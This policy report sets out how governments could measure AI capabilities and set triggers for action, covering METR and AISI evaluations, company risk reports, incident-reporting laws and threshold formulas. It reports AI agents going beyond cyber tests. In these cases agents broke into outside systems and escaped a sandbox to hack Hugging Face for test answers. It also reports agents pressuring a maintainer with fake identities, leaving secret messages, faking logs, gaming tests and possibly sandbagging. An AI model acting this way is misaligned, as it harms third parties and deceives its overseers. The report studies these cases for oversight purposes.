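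Testing can itself cause harm. AISI used to leave internet access on during cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

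### Independent measures

METR publishes the best-known measure of AI capabilities from outside government. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes successfully half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers run the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

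The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures for policymakers, cites METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 50% success. That length, measured by how long the tasks take people, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, an increase of about 180 times. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, unlike most office work, so the estimate doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in 12 hours.

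*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the figure was about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Separate teams using different tasks rarely agree more closely than this.

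Like AISI, METR has had trouble with tests that are too easy. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that the newest models could already do most of them. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models are still becoming harder to measure.

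The newest results are weaker for open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government that tracked only the time horizon would overestimate how close models are to doing research alone, but it would have missed most of this year's progress in hacking if it had tracked only open-ended tasks.

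Cheating by models can also distort capability measurements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. A plan that uses such a figure should specify in advance whether a cheating run counts as a failure, because otherwise officials will argue about it when a trigger is close.

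METR doesn't promise to measure every model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in the summer its page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured. A government that wants every major model measured will have to pay for the evaluations or run them itself.

### Company disclosures

Developers know the most about their unreleased models, so their disclosures can give the earliest warning. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability. At that level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI supported that rating in December, so officials who took the August statement seriously had more than three months' extra notice.

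The problem is that the company chooses what to test and publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models and is unusually detailed. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two points. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, so no disclosure rule could have made it tell a government sooner.

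In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

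This seriously weakens the company's rating as an indicator. If the methods would produce "low" whether or not the risk had risen, a government would learn very little from another "low" rating next year. And if limited capability keeps the risk down, the rating will become less reassuring as models improve.

A second review concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is a long delay for a trigger that is supposed to give time to respond.

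Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that outside investigators should be "verifying" company claims yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. This would benefit a government because its own experts could use the evidence to disagree with the evaluator.

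### Access for outside evaluators

Until recently, companies had a great deal of control over the terms of outside evaluations. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit the summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) worked on unpaid and with limited information from the company. Anthropic could also veto the October review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

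Anthropic and OpenAI both offered evaluators better terms in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

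The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, when Anthropic had promised the access but not yet published the terms. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and shares a building with some employees of AI companies. The October terms address the veto but not the other objections. Still, evaluators with this much access should find things outsiders would miss, and their findings are more useful to a government than a company's own summary.

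These agreements are between a company and a private evaluator, so a government that reads only the published version doesn't see what was redacted. It could close this remaining gap by requiring evaluators to send the unredacted version to its own institute, which would also have to keep the company's secrets.

### Incident reports

New York and the EU, like California, now require companies to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies. Each law defines which incidents count. The UK is further behind. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), ministers said only that they would look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The announcement also warned that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than those governments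 normally deal with. A slow reporting channel might therefore be of little use.

An incident report comes after the harm it describes, but it can give early warning of something worse. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, it may do little damage, but the government learns from the report that agents do this. Reports of near misses are valuable for the same reason, although companies have less incentive to file them.

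The larger difficulty is that companies can report only the incidents they have noticed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It had happened in January, and the earlier search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

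A duty to search for incidents, or earlier access for METR, might have shortened those seven months. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will also tend to report more incidents than one that searches none, so governments should ask for the size of the search along with the number of incidents.

### Economic data

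Government statistics offices already publish employment figures on a fixed timetable and to common standards. For a plan concerned with job losses, however, unemployment is a late indicator, and the figures rarely show whether AI was the cause.

The Government Office for Science's earlier AI scenarios treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. Its 2026 scenarios separate the two so that policymakers don't confuse them. Use can rise a long way before jobs disappear, and it may never lead to many losses if AI mostly helps people do their existing work. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, but that growth alone is little evidence of how employment has changed.

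Tests on real work probably give the best early warning. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. A labour ministry could run the same kind of test each quarter for occupations that employ many people, such as bookkeeping. Surveys cost less but give weaker evidence. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR itself gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

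### When the findings are secret

Some of the most important measurements will never be published. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a test that reveals how to break into a power station's control system should stay secret. But secrecy can also prevent a result from leading to action. The power station's owner may not have anyone with the clearance to read the result, and members of parliament can't tell whether a trigger was reached and ignored.

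METR's agreement with Anthropic for the November review suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. A government could likewise publish, for each reading, whether the trigger had been reached and whether that judgement relied on classified evidence. A few legislators with clearance could check the unpublished parts.

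## Triggers based on AI capability and the rate of progress

### How early a trigger has to be

Once a government can measure what AI models do, it has to choose the level at which it will act. The engineers on the Thames set their trigger level by working back from the critical level. The same reasoning gives a formula for the trigger level when an indicator grows exponentially, as the length of tasks that AI models can complete has in recent years.

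Call the critical level D, and suppose the indicator doubles every T months. The assigned action has a lead time of L months, and testing a model and getting the result to the minister takes another m months. The action therefore takes effect L + m months after a model reaches the trigger. In that time the indicator doubles (L + m)/T times, so the trigger has to be low enough to leave room for those doublings:

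> trigger ≤ D × 2^(−(L + m)/T)

The numbers in this example are invented. A government wants to finish strengthening hospital computer systems before AI models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 5 months. Measuring it takes 2 months, and the work on the hospitals takes 8. The task length doubles twice in those 10 months, so the trigger can be set no higher than 10 hours, a quarter of the critical level.

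Now suppose the doubling time turns out to be 3.5 months. Models go from 10 hours to 40 in 7 months, but the hospitals aren't ready until month 10, which is 3 months late. For the hospitals to be ready in time, the drafters would have had to set the trigger at about 5.5 hours.

Errors of this size happen. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months. A plan with the same ten-month delay that relied on the older estimate would have set its trigger at 42% of the critical level. At the newer rate, the action would have come four months late.

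Infrequent testing also lowers the safe trigger. If the government tests models every three months, a model may pass the trigger just after a test, so the drafters have to add three months to m. In the hospital example, this lowers the trigger from 10 hours to 6.6. By contrast, a government that drafts its orders and signs its contracts in advance might cut the lead time from 8 months to 3, which could raise the trigger to 20 hours. Waiting longer gives officials more evidence that the danger is real before they spend most of the money.

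The formula works only for an indicator that can keep doubling. It doesn't work for a success rate, which can't exceed 100% and can jump from zero to 100% between one model and the next, as it did on Zero Energy.

Drafters also need a margin because nobody knows T in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For models whose weights anyone can download, it suggests a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw such a model later. An indicator that doubles every five months would go from that threshold to the expert level in only five months.

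### How company thresholds differ

A government could save itself work by adopting the thresholds that AI companies already use, but these differ a great deal. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies of three companies and tried to derive shared minimum thresholds from them. This is a shortened version of the wording they found, as of July 2026:

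| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this to many hardened systems without human help |
| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause far worse damage than COVID-19 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make dangerous new ones, or does the work itself |
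| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | One generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm it adds. A model that never leaves its developer's computers could reach a capability threshold like OpenAI's while adding almost no harm.

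Differences between AI companies' safety policies had practical consequences in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke into AISI's small simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High", added safeguards and started an access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no particular response.

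Most companies' thresholds are also too vague for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for risk. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity.

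Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety policy. If a government's plan simply referred to company thresholds, the companies could change the plan's triggers.

### Converting cyber capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues put the cyber thresholds on a common scale by estimating the harm a model adds in a year. For each type of attack, they calculate:

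> expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this difference by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service (a public API), 2 if anyone can download its weights, and close to zero if only the company's staff can use it.

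For ransomware attacks on large organisations, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, causing $4 million in harm each, or $100 billion in total. It assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these would succeed, because Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. The added harm would be $12 billion a year.

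Over ten types of attack, the harm without AI comes to $500 billion a year, and a publicly available Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. The results for other kinds of release are:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | If harm without AI is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
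| Anyone, with filters for dangerous requests | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe under California's SB-53. On the paper's central estimate, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them.

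Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The $500 billion figure comes from earlier research and has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to that total, and the release factors are their own guesses. They put the success rate for attacks on large organisations at 60%, but multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives 8.4%, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

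The calculation also leaves out the use of AI in defence. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. But the calculation counts only extra attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion.

A bigger problem is that $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any widely available tool that made cybercrime slightly easier would exceed the $1 billion. The California figure is also for a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of mostly small incidents.

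The total also depends little on the capability that AISI tests. By the paper's figures, a model that failed every attempt at The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion through phishing, fraud and other common crimes. A minister who used $1 billion as the trigger would have had to act on much weaker models, and the calculation wouldn't have shown that Mythos Preview was something new.

The paper's 1.5% figure is probably its most useful part. It is a guess, but a developer that promises to sell a dangerous model only to vetted customers could replace it with a measurement by having outside testers try to get access under false identities and publishing how often they succeed.

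### The proposed cyber trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger with a series of steps, which doesn't rely on the dollar figures. The lowest step is reached when a model completes The Last Ones at all, which no model in their records had done before 2026. Two higher steps cover models that find unknown flaws by themselves and models that break into hardened networks from start to finish.

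The test conditions have to be the same for every company. Models do better when they can use more tokens, and AISI has found no point at which the improvement stops. The paper therefore sets a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. This makes results comparable, but a criminal or a foreign government could use more.

The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't set off the trigger. This rule has no effect, because with the type of interval the paper specifies, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A drafter could guard against luck by requiring the lower end to be above 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts.

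Missing a capability through bad luck is just as much of a problem. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a government that tests it only ten times has a 35% chance of seeing nothing but failures. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4%.

The steps are also close together in time. Mythos Preview reached the lowest in April 2026. Less than five months later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This was only six weeks after Anterola and colleagues had published their proposal. An action triggered by the lowest step, with a lead time of eight months, would have come too late for the highest.

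### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that it can't yet produce a usable trigger. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Experts can estimate how a novice would fare at each stage, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check those estimates against. For cyberattacks, researchers can use breach reports and tests on simulated networks.

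The available tests mostly cover the early stages, where an attacker needs information. Models now do so well on one set of written questions about biological threats that the questions can't distinguish between them. On a harder test of practical virology, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later stages, which require materials and laboratory skill.

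Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering a whole attack. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, both below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

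The paper describes how a future trigger would work. Experts would estimate how much AI helps the attacker at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The trigger would be an increase in the attacker's overall chance of success by some factor, such as two. The paper argues that gains in the early stages leave this overall chance unchanged, so the increase would have to come from the difficult physical stages.

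That last argument doesn't fit the paper's own formula. The formula multiplies the chances together, so tripling any one of them triples the result. If AI raises a novice's chance of passing an early stage from 30% to 90%, the attack becomes three times as likely, even if 999 people in 1,000 still fail a later stage. The attack remains very unlikely, but a trigger defined as a ratio should go off. Drafters would have to choose between a ratio and an absolute probability, which nobody can measure.

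Companies have dealt with the missing evidence by taking precautions. Anthropic has treated its models as over its lower biological threshold since May 2025, when it couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 without "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed OpenAI's own threshold. A government could use the same rule as its trigger and act once the evidence can no longer rule out the danger. Under that rule, it would have ordered DNA suppliers to start screening in 2025. That would probably have been reasonable, because screening is fairly cheap and also protects against people who don't use AI.

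### Detecting a break in the trend

AI that speeds up AI research could lead to harm by more than one route, so Anterola and colleagues look for a sudden increase in the pace of AI progress rather than estimating any of those routes.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, but the paper points out that these can amount to the same extra progress. At twice the usual pace, a company makes two years of progress in one year and ends up a year ahead. At five times the usual pace, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, and is also a year ahead. The paper adopts the fivefold version as the shared minimum. It takes a more capable AI to reach it, so every company should be able to accept it. Applying it takes three steps:

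1. Measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones.
2. Fit a trend line to the company's scores over a fixed period in the past, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, gradual acceleration would raise the baseline too and might never register as a break.
3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one from at least three months earlier. The trigger goes off if the score has risen at least five times as fast as the trend.

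Anterola and colleagues apply this to Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, which was 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score from 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. The trigger requires five times the baseline, so Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points to set it off.

The calculation is approximate because the baseline comes from two models instead of a fitted line, and the scores come from a chart. Even if both differences were off by two points in the least favourable direction, the ratio would still be about 3.4.

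The threshold of five times the trend is harder to defend. A company whose progress ran at four times the trend for a year would make four years of progress without setting off the trigger. Even at five times the trend, the trigger would go off late, because after three months the company would already be a year ahead. If that pace continued and the government's action took eight months to take effect, the company would make another 40 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

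The measurement also lags, because a new model's score reflects the help that older models gave in building it. The new model's own contribution appears only in its successor's score. Companies could delay a release to make progress look slower, which is one reason to date models by the end of training instead of by release. Only an auditor with access to the company could confirm when training ended.

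AI progress may also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress deserves a response whatever causes it, because defenders have less time to adapt. That seems right for a government that wants to speed up its defences, but officials need to know the cause if the assigned action is to restrict the use of AI in research.

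### When the measurement falls on both sides of the trigger

Anthropic's threshold was tested in autumn 2026, when METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

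Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This would set off a trigger of 2 if the upper end of the interval counts, but not if the best estimate counts or if the lower end has to pass 2, as in the cyber proposal. Most thresholds are set without specifying which of these figures counts. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators collect more data when the interval includes the threshold. This is sensible when there is time, but the plan should give them a deadline.

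The company's own public statement was less informative. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader might reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

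Outsiders can't easily determine how much AI R&D is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Better indicators would also help. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could show whether AI is responsible for a speed-up. Anthropic produced the first figures itself, but plans to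 have outside evaluators working within the company monitor such measures.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not pass each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without changing its loss.

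### False alarms and missed alarms

Capability, expected harm and the rate of progress each have different blind spots:

| Trigger | What it can miss | What can set it off falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model completes a simulated attack | Dangers that nobody tests for, and models that hold back during tests | Success on a network with no defenders, or one lucky attempt |
| Expected harm: a model adds $1 billion of damage a year | Attacks with no past record | Pessimistic guesses about criminals, or leaving out better defences |
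| Rate of progress: five times the trend | Steady progress to a dangerous level, or a jump in one skill that barely moves the index | More computing power, or a change in the benchmarks |

A trigger on the rate of progress can't replace one on capability, because at the baseline pace of 16 points a year, Anthropic's models could eventually reach any critical level without breaking the trend. A rate trigger works better as a warning that T has changed and that the government should lower its other triggers.

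Expected-harm triggers can also fail if officials compare each new model only with models that are already available. Each model may add too little harm to set off the trigger, even as the total keeps growing. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. Officials can avoid it by using a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021.

The number of false alarms a government should accept depends mostly on what the action costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an order to DNA suppliers costs £50 million, and that acting late would cost £5 billion if the danger is real. The order is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. If the action costs £2 billion, as taking a widely used model out of service might, that chance would have to exceed 40%.

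Taken literally, the first figure would justify 99 false alarms for every real one, which no government could keep up. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, whereas missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. After a few unnecessary orders, suppliers would start asking for exemptions and ministers would start granting them.

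One way to limit this is to have two triggers, an early one for cheap preparation and a later one for expensive measures. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. When it warned in August that the model might be "Critical", it also announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It confirmed the rating two weeks later. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, which is considerable but a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the model. A government would need much more than two weeks between its triggers.

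### When people disagree about the threshold

Critics of this kind of planning can point to evidence that disagreement about a threshold blocks action. Mengesha cites experiments in which players decide how much to pay to prevent a shared climate disaster. When they don't know exactly where the disaster begins, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand what is at stake. Each player expects the others to pay too little and so sees no point in paying. Companies and governments that disagree about when AI becomes dangerous could fail to cooperate for the same reason.

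Anterola and colleagues propose shared minimum thresholds. Everyone would agree on one minimum and one way of measuring it, and anyone could be stricter. If such a minimum had existed for The Last Ones in April 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to strengthen their safeguards that month. But a minimum acceptable to everyone is usually low, as the fivefold trigger shows, and nobody can enforce it yet. SB-53 penalises a company for breaking its own policy, but not for missing a shared standard. A national government could fix both problems at home by writing a stricter minimum into law.

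Mengesha's reply requires less agreement. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans in a public authority's registry, including their thresholds, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Their thresholds could differ as long as their procedures were compatible. This addresses the problem in the experiments because each party can see what the others intend. But Mengesha admits that organisations may file plans they can't or don't mean to carry out, and suggests that they could put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act.

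Disagreement about a critical level also matters less when the indicator grows quickly. Suppose one adviser puts the critical level in the hospital example at 20 hours and another puts it at 80. If the task length doubles every five months, models will go from one level to the other in ten months. With the same delays as before, the first adviser wants a trigger at 5 hours and the second at 20. The government can draft the orders and hire inspectors at 5 hours, and leave the expensive work until models reach 20 hours or new evidence shows that the first adviser was right.

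## Triggers based on incidents

A trigger based on incidents responds to something that an AI model, or a person using one, has already done. Unlike a trigger based on capability tests, which measure what a model can do when asked, it needs no forecast of where a capability might lead.

### The path of an incident

Somebody has to detect an incident and report it to an authority, which then classifies it against a definition or a scale of harm. If the incident is serious enough, officials escalate it by passing it to a higher authority or moving to a stronger level of response.

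AISI's *Incident Report* gives a timeline of an accident in its own cyber testing in July 2026. AI agents first went beyond the exercise on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, but no resulting harm. AISI told GitHub, the platform the agent had used, before publishing its findings. The AI minister reported the incident to Parliament on 7 September.

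The hour was quick, but nobody had noticed anything for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The incident was also hard to classify. The maintainer refused the code, so scoring the incident by the harm done would put it near the bottom of the scale. Yet AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had separated failure from success.

### What three laws count as an incident

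*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have done so, and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Legislators have mostly chosen narrower definitions.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | High-risk systems: 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. The most capable general-purpose models: "without undue delay" | The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 for high-risk systems,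 and the European Commission later proposed a delay |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event, listed below | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers, in a text that the governor moved closer to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

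Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's definition is the most specific. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
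- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident also has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

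The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained such a model, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must review each report. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but doesn't have to. From 2027 it also publishes anonymised totals each year. A company could report the theft of a model that had already led to deaths, and the state would meet its own obligations by reviewing the report, a gap that Mengesha and colleagues noted in such duties.

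### The incident that fell below California's threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their safety filters off. The test environment's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

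On 10 August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion is open to argument because it applies to an evaluation designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Mission Local cites METR's finding that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could say that this deception fell outside the purpose of the test. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law gives no measure for that.

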